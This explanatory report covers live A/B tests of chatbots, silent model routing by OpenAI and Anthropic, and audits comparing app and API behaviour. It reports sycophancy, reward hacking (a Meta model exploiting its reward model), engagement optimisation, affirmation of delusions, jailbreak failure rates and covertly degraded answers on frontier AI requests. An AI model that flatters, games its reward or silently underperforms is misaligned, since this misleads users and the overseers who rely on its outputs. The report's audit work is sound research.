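Some companies mention live tests when they advertise a new model. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announced a new version of the company's chatbot on November 17. It disclosed that from November 1 to 14, xAI had sent preliminary builds to a growing share of traffic on its website, its mobile apps and the social network X, which the company called a "silent rollout". During those two weeks, xAI also ran blind comparisons on live traffic, in which the new model beat the previous one 64.78% of the time.

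The announcement reported the result to two decimal places but did not state the number of comparisons, whether users or another AI model judged them, or the share of traffic each build received. Anyone who tested Grok in the first half of that month could have reached the old model or one of several unfinished ones.

The safety results that xAI published on the same day are a reason to interpret the win rate cautiously. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The previous model, Grok 4, went along with the suggestion 7% of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it did not. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, the share of dishonest answers rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 46% without. xAI writes in the card that its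 training made the model less sycophantic, but Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on the sycophancy test.

As with GPT-4o, the version that did better in live comparisons was also more sycophantic. The figures do not show that sycophancy was why the new model did better, since it also differed in style and creativity, and the test of wrong suggestions does not measure flattery in ordinary conversation. Grok 4.1 is now out of date, as the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

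Companies can tell users when they are part of a live comparison. In the same month as the Grok rollout, Google tested a new version of AI Mode, the chatbot-style part of its search engine. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (2025) describes a screen that showed two responses side by side, with a notice that searchers were giving feedback on a new version and a question about which response they preferred. A researcher who saw that screen would know to record it or discard the answer.

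### Experiments to keep people talking

The most detailed accounts of live experiments come from research papers by makers of companionship and entertainment chatbots. The makers' stated aim is engagement, meaning how often and how long people use the product.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on users of Chai Research's app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In the control arm, users received the chatbot's replies as usual. In the other arms, the chatbot wrote several replies to each message, normally four. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, estimated how engaging each reply was, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

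The main experiment lasted 30 days and used groups of at least 10,000 new users. The researchers compared three ways of training the second model:

| What the second model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
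| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The variant with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention, so a company choosing by conversation length would have released a different variant from one choosing by retention. The paper's abstract links the gain of about 30% in retention to a gain of up to 70% in conversation length, but the 70% comes from other tests. None of these measurements shows whether talking to the chatbot more made people feel better or worse.

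The researchers also deliberately delayed the replies. One extra second shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds by about 6%. Using engagement to judge what a chatbot writes can therefore mislead, because people may stay longer with the faster of two variants even when the text is identical.

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment on the same platform. One group of users got a chatbot that picked one of three small models at random for each reply. What the other models had written earlier in the conversation influenced each model's replies. Other groups each got a single model, either one of the three or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Over 30 days, the blended chatbot produced more engagement and better retention than GPT-3.5. A tester with one account in the blended group could have received replies from all three small models.

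Meta ran such experiments on a larger scale. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. From the public launch in July 2024 to April 2025, the company tested eight new versions in A/B tests that lasted seven days each, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm. It used two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user engaged with the characters. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. For each measure, Meta calculated

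lift = 100 × (average in the test arm / average in the control arm − 1)

The largest breadth lift that Meta found was 8.8%. If people in the control arm used the characters on two days a week on average, a lift of that size would bring this to about 2.2 days. The largest depth lift was 19.4%, but depth is the less reliable measure because it leaves out people who did not engage. If a new version attracts casual users who would otherwise have stayed away, average depth can fall even though nobody uses the characters less.

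Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The exception, version 12, had almost no effect on breadth and lowered depth by 2.9%. Meta had trained it to score well on a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people will prefer. The reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts taken from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testers. The engineers concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and set a limit of 65% for later versions. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Live tests are good at catching models like this one, which looked excellent by the company's own predictions but which users liked less.

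Meta's experience also supports OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learns to favor flattery. They chose to use such predictions only to help select training examples, not directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

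### How many tests, how large, and how safe

Companies acknowledged these tests because a release failed in public, customers noticed something, a result helped advertise a model, or employees wanted to publish a method. Without such a reason, an experiment can end without any public record. The known cases show that companies test chatbot variants on live users, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often.

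Even in a detailed account, the headline number can understate how many experiments a company ran. The abstract of Meta's paper mentions eight released versions, but the paper also describes small live tests of three versions before the public launch and at least two that compared training methods, for a total of at least 13 for one product. OpenAI described its A/B test as a normal stage in updating ChatGPT. If it had tested only three candidates on users for each of its five major updates to GPT-4o, users would have encountered 15 variants within a year, not counting tests of system prompts or tools.

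The accounts are also uneven on the size of the arms and on what the companies checked beforehand.

| Experiment | Published size of an arm | Safety checks described before live use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | "A small number" of users | Yes, but without a required test for sycophancy |
| Anthropic, plan mode | A few thousand users in the strictest arm | None described |
| Anthropic, Pro sign-ups | About 2% of new sign-ups | Not applicable, since the model's behavior did not change |
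| xAI, Grok 4.1 | A growing share, without figures | For Grok 4.1, but not specifically for the preliminary builds |
| Meta, AI characters | Usually 10% of traffic | Automated tests and a review by people who try to provoke failures |
| Chai, choosing among replies | At least 10,000 new users in the 30-day tests | None described |
| Chai, blended models | 10,000 or more in the text, 5,000 in a figure caption | None described |

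An outside tester can learn little from a number of users without the total, and can use a percentage only if they know when the experiment ran. Meta's figure is the most useful. A tester with 29 accounts would probably reach an arm of that size, but only if they used all the accounts during the seven days of the test. The paper appeared in March 2026, almost a year after the last of the release tests it describes had ended.

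The safety column cannot be read as a simple yes or no. OpenAI checked its candidates before the A/B test but missed the fault because it was checking mainly for other kinds of harm. Meta states that only versions that passed both of its reviews reached users, which is the clearest assurance any of these companies gave. It reports results on unnecessary refusals, preachiness and formatting for each version, but not the rate of unsafe replies. The remaining accounts do not show whether anyone evaluated each arm separately or the company assumed that a variant close to an approved model was safe enough to try.

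## Switching models by message or by account

An A/B test assigns variants at random. A chatbot can also switch models based on what a user has just written, how old the user appears to be, or how much of a plan's allowance is left. This kind of switching is concentrated on particular subjects and people, so it may affect very little of a company's traffic but most of the messages in a test of, for example, how a chatbot responds to someone in distress.

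### The router launched with GPT-5

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users picked a model from a list that OpenAI's chief executive called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). GPT-5 replaced most of the list with a router and several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, which answered most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which worked through harder ones at length before answering. The router chose between them according to the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

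OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and which answers were correct. The same question could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if neither model had changed.

The choice of model also affected safety. OpenAI tested both models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%. The rate for "GPT-5" in the app therefore depended on how often the router chose each model.

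Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was one model, and the launch went badly. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the answers might contain small contradictions because the router was sending parts of one query to different models, but could not confirm this. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing. It also brought back GPT-4o for paying users, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reported. After 3,000 messages in a week, ChatGPT moved even people who had chosen GPT-5 Thinking by hand to its mini version.

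### The September 2025 episode

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced a further exception to users' choice of model. The company would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

Later that month, users found that this kind of switching had begun. People who had selected GPT-4o reported that emotional messages got more guarded replies, apparently from another model. An undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, objected that GPT-5 was answering while the screen still showed "GPT-4o". On September 27, an X user published ChatGPT web traffic data suggesting an automatic switch to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

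The most detailed user analysis, Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), appeared the next day. It examined 48 exchanges, including messages meant for GPT-5 itself. The traffic data showed that an "autoswitcher" was enabled and which model had answered. Messages that led to a switch included affectionate remarks to a persona called Nexus and questions about it. In one pair, a plain request to condense the last reply went to the selected model, while the same request preceded by praise for Nexus went to gpt-5-chat-safety.

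In a response that Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. It decided message by message, and the switch was temporary.

Turley did not name gpt-5-chat-safety or specify what triggered a switch, so those details come from users' evidence. The traffic data is good evidence of the name OpenAI's servers attached to each reply, but much weaker evidence of what triggered a switch. Lex picked out the messages that had caused a switch and then classified them, which does not show how many emotional messages stayed with the selected model. The two requests to condense a reply also came at different points in a conversation, and one pair cannot rule out other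 causes. According to The Decoder, users identified a second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to handle possibly illegal requests, but this too was an inference.

Lex argued that OpenAI had announced a system for acute distress but built one for any emotional message. The announcement gave acute distress only as an example, so the wider scope did not strictly contradict it. But few readers would have expected the system to cover a friendly remark to a persona.

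The Decoder reported that, at the time, ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models, though Turley said it would name the active model if asked. Another forum post, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a notice under some replies stating that GPT-5 had been used, while the model menu still showed GPT-4o. The post is undated, so it does not establish when the notices began.

On October 3, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and began sending sensitive messages to it instead of to a reasoning model if the user had selected automatic routing or a model without reasoning. OpenAI made the change because, according to its *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant now handled these messages equally well and replied faster. Someone who tested GPT-4o on messages of acute distress in late September and again in mid-October could have reached two different models,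 neither of them GPT-4o.

### Why switch, and why users objected

OpenAI justified switching by saying that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. On its sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040, which is some reason to prefer the reasoning model to GPT-4o. A person in crisis may have chosen GPT-4o because it is agreeable, and that person is unlikely to stop and select a more careful model, so an automatic switch can help them when an optional one probably would not.

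The October update complicates this argument. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts and, by its own measure, reduced inadequate responses to distress by 65–80%. This supports the claim that the choice of model matters to people in distress. It also shows that a company can make the default model safer, which reduces the need to switch away from it. OpenAI measured the quality of the replies, not what happened to the people who received them.

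Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users complained they could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. One called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others wrote that a change of tone spoiled creative work, and Lex objected to treating ordinary affection as a possible crisis. The complaint about notice is easier to address than the one about choice, because a company can label every switched reply and still insist on the switch. Labels would not satisfy people who had paid for a particular model, but with them users and researchers would know which model had answered.

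### Suspected misuse

OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the model as the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity and explains that the company wanted to keep those abilities from attackers. On February 12, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower, turned on its logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The subscriber posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026). In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user repeated what appears to be a company statement that OpenAI planned to add notices for rerouted users, so the switching had begun before the notices did.

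*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, Codex displayed a notice and its logs named the model. Repeated flags could also lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account, whatever its subject, until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced checks that delay an answer without changing the model. The user can retry with a weaker model, and OpenAI promised to "not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only that control, and in late 2026 OpenAI still listed rerouting among its cybersecurity safeguards. When a request is rerouted, a message may tell the user about the fallback model. In the API, a flagged request can instead return an error, and a customer can temporarily lose access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

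When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the app openly passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 still answered requests about building frontier AI models, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less effective without telling the user. The company had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologized after researchers protested and promised to make the safeguard visible.

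Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but they might have affected almost every request in a test of how well Fable 5 could help build AI models.

Anthropic now uses separate classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) and different fallbacks for different models. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

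| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 selected | Opus 5.5 selected | Opus 5 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model answers | Blocked | Blocked |

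Each time, the user sees a notice and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the fallback model until the user changes it back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up.

Anthropic accepts that these classifiers also catch legitimate work. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies this on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything about the subject.

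### Age and subscription plan

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT's users from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they are active and how long their accounts have existed. If it predicts that a user is under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which handles violence, romantic roleplay, dieting and other subjects more cautiously. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes added safeguards and feature limits rather than a different model, but the account still gets a different variant. When an updated prediction moves an adult account, the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the account settings show the current age category.

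TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults have complained of being placed in the teen version by mistake. New test accounts may be especially prone to this because they have little history, and OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* said the company would default to the under-18 version when it had incomplete information. A researcher who opens dozens of accounts to find a rare experimental arm could therefore end up with too many in the teen version, unless they check the age setting on each.

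Subscription limits also cause switches. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, although they could not select the mini model themselves. In September 2026, the company stopped switching Plus and Pro subscribers to a smaller voice model when they reached their limit, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*, a copy of its release notes with a Hungarian title.

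### When the test itself causes the switch

A tester who studies sensitive behavior has to send sensitive messages, and those are the messages most likely to reach another model. Suppose the selected model responds badly to 10% of messages about suicide. A router passes 80% of these messages to a stricter model, which responds badly to 2%. If the router is equally likely to catch the messages that the selected model would handle badly and those it would handle well, the tester will measure

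0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

This invented figure is correct for people who send such messages through the app, but it is far too low for the selected model and would mislead a developer who planned to use that model without the router. Discarding the switched replies may not correct the figure, because the messages that the router left with the selected model may be milder or less explicit than the rest.

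Switching models by message can completely invalidate a comparison between them. After October 3, 2025, a tester who compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 Instant on messages of acute distress could have been comparing GPT-5 Instant with itself, and would have concluded that the two were equally safe. Testing on more accounts would not have helped, since the router could make the same switch on all of them. A comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 5 on risky biology questions has the same problem, but there the tester can see the switch from the labels.

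Asking ChatGPT which model is active is a poor substitute for a label. OpenAI's safety router routed each message separately, so the model that answered the question might not have been the one that wrote the reply under test.

The order of the prompts can also affect the results. If a tester sends 200 prompts about hacking and then 200 harmless ones for comparison, the first set may lead the company to restrict the account before the second set begins. Using a separate account for each set avoids this. In Claude, a tester also needs a new conversation for each prompt, because a switch carries over to later messages. With automatic switching off, the tester can count the blocked requests and attribute the remaining answers to the selected model. However, most users leave switching on, so the fallback model would have answered the requests that were blocked in the test.

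## The same questions asked through the app and through the API

Most research on how chatbots behave uses the API, because a program can send thousands of prompts and record the answers automatically. For example, a review cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, November 2026) found that 96% of 113 papers on sycophancy tested models mainly through APIs. Several teams have sent the same prompts through the API and through the app or website to check whether API results hold for both. They found differences in most of the products they tested, but disagree about whether the API or the app or website behaves worse.

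### Seven chatbots and nine tests

Wang and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison between March and May 2026. They tested two versions of ChatGPT (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two modes of Gemini 3 Flash. For each, they chose the API model that seemed the closest match based on the company's documentation, but they could not confirm that the app and the API used the same weights.

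Six of the nine tests measure general ability, such as school mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense. The full versions contain 28,659 questions, too many to ask repeatedly through an app, so the team used a published selection of 858. Two more tests, BBQ and AA-Omniscience, had 200 questions each. BBQ checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and AA-Omniscience asks for expert-level facts.

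The last test, AITA, measures sycophancy. It draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The test has 100 pairs of posts. In each pair, one post is by a writer the forum judged blameless, and the other describes the same conflict from the other party's point of view. A model that tells both people they are blameless is siding with whoever asks.

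The team put every question to the app and to the API five times, spreading the runs over several accounts per company. They also took steps to make the two conditions as alike as possible:

- **Accounts and network:** All accounts with one company had the same subscription and visible settings, and all requests came from the same network. This removes differences between plans and between locations, but not between arms of an experiment.
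- **Personalization:** The team turned off memory and chat history, and used new browser profiles so that no cookies carried over from one run to the next.
- **Tools:** They switched off all tools except Gemini's web search. To every Gemini prompt they instead added a request not to search, in the API as well as the app.
- **Timing:** For each question, the software prepared all the chats and API requests, waited until every one was ready, and then submitted them within seconds of each other. A product update between two test days therefore could not create a false difference.
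- **Text:** The software typed the prompts, because one app turned long pasted prompts into file attachments. It stripped the formatting from the replies and graded both sets in the same way. One of the researchers checked 1,280 graded answers, mostly ones marked wrong, and agreed with the software's reading of 98.7% of them.

Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems scored higher through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Of the 63 combinations of system and test, 42 showed a statistically significant difference. Scores were higher through the API in 40 of these and through the app in two, both involving GPT 5.3 Instant.

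The gap ranged from 0.3 points on science exam questions to 11.9 on AITA. The paper counts resisting sycophancy as accuracy, so AITA raises the overall average. The average gap on the other eight tests is about 2.4 points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, at 28.4 points. It sided with both parties in 27.4% of the AITA pairs through the API and 55.8% in the app. On tests of ability, the largest gap was 19.0 points. GPT 5.4 Thinking answered 94.0% of WinoGrande questions correctly through the API and 75.0% in the app. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two words fits a blank in a sentence.

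These two gaps differ in how much they varied between runs. Haiku's AITA gap was nearly the same in all five runs, even though the team rotated the runs among accounts. This suggests a cause that affected all the accounts, such as the app's normal configuration. The WinoGrande gap had a standard error of 4.9 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between single runs, whereas random variation in the answers would produce only about 4.

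Something therefore seems to have changed between the WinoGrande runs, even though the team did them all on March 8. Assigning accounts to different arms of an experiment could produce this pattern, but so could a temporary fault or a change in how long the model reasoned. Shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT 5.4 still scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning switched off.

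The apps were also less consistent. Two API runs agreed 96.9% of the time on whether the model got a question right, compared with 94.8% for two app runs. Either ordinary noise or a mixture of variants would lower the agreement rate.

Differences of a few points matter most when people use test scores to rank models. Wang and colleagues measured how well the API's ranking of the seven systems matched the app's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average over the nine tests was 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on the academic knowledge test, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. API tests can therefore identify the better of two very unequal chatbots, but they are unreliable for comparing similar ones. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet scored 5.1 points higher than Haiku through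 the API but 0.7 points lower in the app.

### Matching the system prompt and settings

An app adds a hidden system prompt that a plain API request lacks. To see whether this explained the gap, Wang and colleagues repeated the API tests on five systems, adding publicly circulating copies of the apps' system prompts. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the apps' 94.8%, so the prompts may explain much of the gap.

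The prompts did not close the gap in scores. The paper reports an average absolute gap of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging the 45 gaps it lists gives lower figures, 3.8 and 4.2, but the conclusion is the same.

The overall average conceals large changes in sycophancy, however. The table shows how often each system sided with both parties in AITA.

| System | API | API with the circulating system prompt | App |
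|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |

The system prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its behavior in the app. It made Opus less sycophantic, even though Opus was more sycophantic in the app than through the API, and it raised Gemini's rate well above the app's. Either the copies of the prompts differ from those in use, or other layers of the app also affect sycophancy. The prompt alone tripled Gemini's rate, so if a company tested two system prompts on its users, the two groups could see very different behavior.

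Changing the API's other settings had little effect. The team varied the temperature and a related setting that affects word choice, and found no significant change in accuracy. Varying the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight comparisons, by 2.2 points. However, they ran these checks only on BBQ and a sentence-completion test, where the gaps were already small, so the checks provide little evidence about the large gaps on AITA and WinoGrande.

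### What the account checks can rule out

Wang and colleagues found no significant differences in the account comparison described earlier, but they used only BBQ. They collected about 600 answers from each account, so they would probably have detected a difference of five points or more.

The result applies only to answers to multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. An experiment that made a chatbot warmer or more flattering might leave those answers unchanged. The team did not repeat the account comparison on AITA, where such an experiment would be easier to detect, or on WinoGrande, where the runs varied so much. The comparison would also have missed an experiment that included all three accounts or none of them.

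Still, a small A/B test is a poor explanation for the general gap between app and API. The gap appeared in all seven systems, and a few accounts are unlikely to keep landing in test arms that include only a small share of users. Experiments more plausibly explain an isolated result that varies from run to run.

Two further checks tested whether earlier questions in a conversation, or the hour and day of the test, affected individual answers. The paper is inconsistent about whether the main BBQ runs kept earlier questions in the conversation, but this probably matters little. Haiku scored 84.0% in the main runs and 83.1% when every question started a new conversation, and ChatGPT scored 93.9% and 93.7%. The hour and day explained almost none of the variation in correct answers.

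One result from the account check remains unexplained. Claude Sonnet scored about 84% on BBQ in the three accounts that used it, but 93.1% on the same questions in the main app runs. This nine-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between app and API. The lower score is almost the same as Haiku's, so Haiku may have answered some of the questions or the results may have been mislabeled. The app may also have changed.

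### Two audits that disagree about ChatGPT

Klem and Peters used the same collection of Reddit conflicts in April and May 2026, with 1,000 pairs instead of 100. They asked each question once through the API and three times in the app. Three of their four models were also in Wang and colleagues' audit, so the two studies can be compared on how often each of those models sided with both parties.

| Model | Wang and colleagues: API | Wang and colleagues: app | Klem and Peters: API | Klem and Peters: app |
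|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 29.4% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14.2% | 33.2% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not tested | Not tested | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Both teams found Claude and Gemini more sycophantic in the app than through the API, and their figures for Sonnet are close. For ChatGPT, Klem and Peters found a 24-point gap, while Wang and colleagues found a small, statistically insignificant one in the other direction. Both teams used the same API alias, and their test dates overlapped in the second week of May.

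Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Klem and Peters told the models to reply with only one of two verdicts, while Wang and colleagues' software also recognized the verdict that everyone was at fault. Wang and colleagues' smaller sample makes their rates less precise, by several percentage points. They also used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which OpenAI may configure differently from accounts on other plans.

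On May 5, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in the ChatGPT app, so anyone who wanted to keep testing GPT-5.3 had to select it. The two teams' accounts may also have been in different arms of an experiment, which neither team could check.

Klem and Peters measured three other forms of sycophancy, including softened criticism, which was more common in the app for all four models. They used GPT-4o to grade all three forms, and its grades agreed only weakly with two people's grades. Their result on siding with both parties is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a grader. It also held in each of the three app runs, and setting the API's temperature to 0 did not change its direction for any of the three models that allowed this setting.

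DeepSeek is the main exception. Its app sided with both parties about half as often as its API, the largest gap in the study. Klem and Peters suggest that a cultural emphasis on social harmony in China might contribute to this. This explanation is speculative, and it would have to account for why the effect appeared only in the app, since the same company makes both the app and the API.

### Long conversations about delusions and conspiracies

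The tests so far used single questions, but people in distress often talk to a chatbot at length. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's app and API in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers tried each of 14 opening messages on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API. Most of the messages were about conspiracy theories or experiences resembling mania or psychosis.

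Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. For the app, research assistants copied the messages between Kimi K2 and the chatbot by hand, using temporary chats so that nothing carried over. Two research assistants then marked each instance of eight behaviors in a reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The negative behaviors were flattery, escalation, harmful advice and treating a delusion as true. The positive ones were disagreeing with the user, calming things down, changing the subject to something safer and suggesting outside help.

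| Average total strength per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Positive behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o showed 1.7 times as much negative behavior through the API as in the app. Its score for suggesting outside help was 0.02 through the API and 0.81 in the app. The gap in negative behavior shrank as the conversations went on and had disappeared by about the fifteenth turn.

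GPT-5 showed slightly more negative and less positive behavior in the app than through the API. But with only 14 conversations in each condition, the difference in negative behavior is less than half its standard error. The study is good evidence of a gap for GPT-4o but weak evidence of an opposite gap for GPT-5.

The grades are also imprecise. The correlation between the two human graders was 0.41 for the separate behaviors and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was only 0.09 for harmful advice, so the grades for that behavior mean little on their own. The main findings still held with every grader, including GPT-5, which graded the same replies.

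Another weakness is that the researchers reached the API through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter for a different study, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, after the results they got through it differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. OpenRouter could also account for some of the gap for GPT-4o, but an effect common to all requests through it would not explain why the gap for GPT-5 was so much smaller.

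OpenAI's safety router is a more specific possible cause. By late September 2025, it was moving some emotional messages from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues tested the API in early October and found no indication that the router was active there. If they tested the app at about the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies that they attributed to GPT-4o. If GPT-5 wrote between half and three quarters of the app's replies, the averages would be close to those in the table, so the router could explain the gap, although this doesn't show that it did.

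The researchers also found a large change over time. Spiral-Bench, the benchmark they had adapted, had tested the same GPT-5 endpoint in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's launch. On the same 14 opening messages, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, and roughly the reverse in early October. A difference in the test procedure is an unlikely cause, because the same dated version of GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations and GPT-4o's results hardly changed.

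The endpoint, "gpt-5-chat-latest", was an alias that OpenAI said pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's October 3 update to GPT-5 Instant is consistent with the result, but the study does not establish that its API tests reached the updated model. The two results give opposite impressions of GPT-5's safety.

### Sensitive and contested questions

If companies filter their apps more strictly than their APIs, the apps should give more guarded answers to sensitive questions. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2025 with 100 statements about religion, politics, hatred, sexuality and crime. They sent each statement to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once through the API and once on the website, and asked several judges which reply was more moderated, meaning more restricted or guarded.

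| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, judging together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

In all three sets of judgments, moderation was stricter on the websites, but this evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the difference is systematic. The two people found the website stricter in nine cases and the API stricter in five, a split that could easily be due to chance. Claude Haiku found a much larger difference, but for ChatGPT it agreed with the two people on only 14% of the statements. A separate program that classified each reply individually found far more moderation on ChatGPT's website than through its API (86% of replies against 26%), but less on Gemini's website than through its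 API (78% against 89%).

Reply length may have influenced the judges. ChatGPT's replies averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. ChatGPT's router may also have sent some statements to a different GPT-5 model from the one in the API. That would be a real difference between the products, but not one caused by a content filter.

In a larger study of 15 models from 12 places, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*) found that moderation also varied substantially with the location of the request. The team sent every request in its comparison of websites and APIs from California. This prevents location from creating a false gap between the two, but the results may not hold elsewhere.

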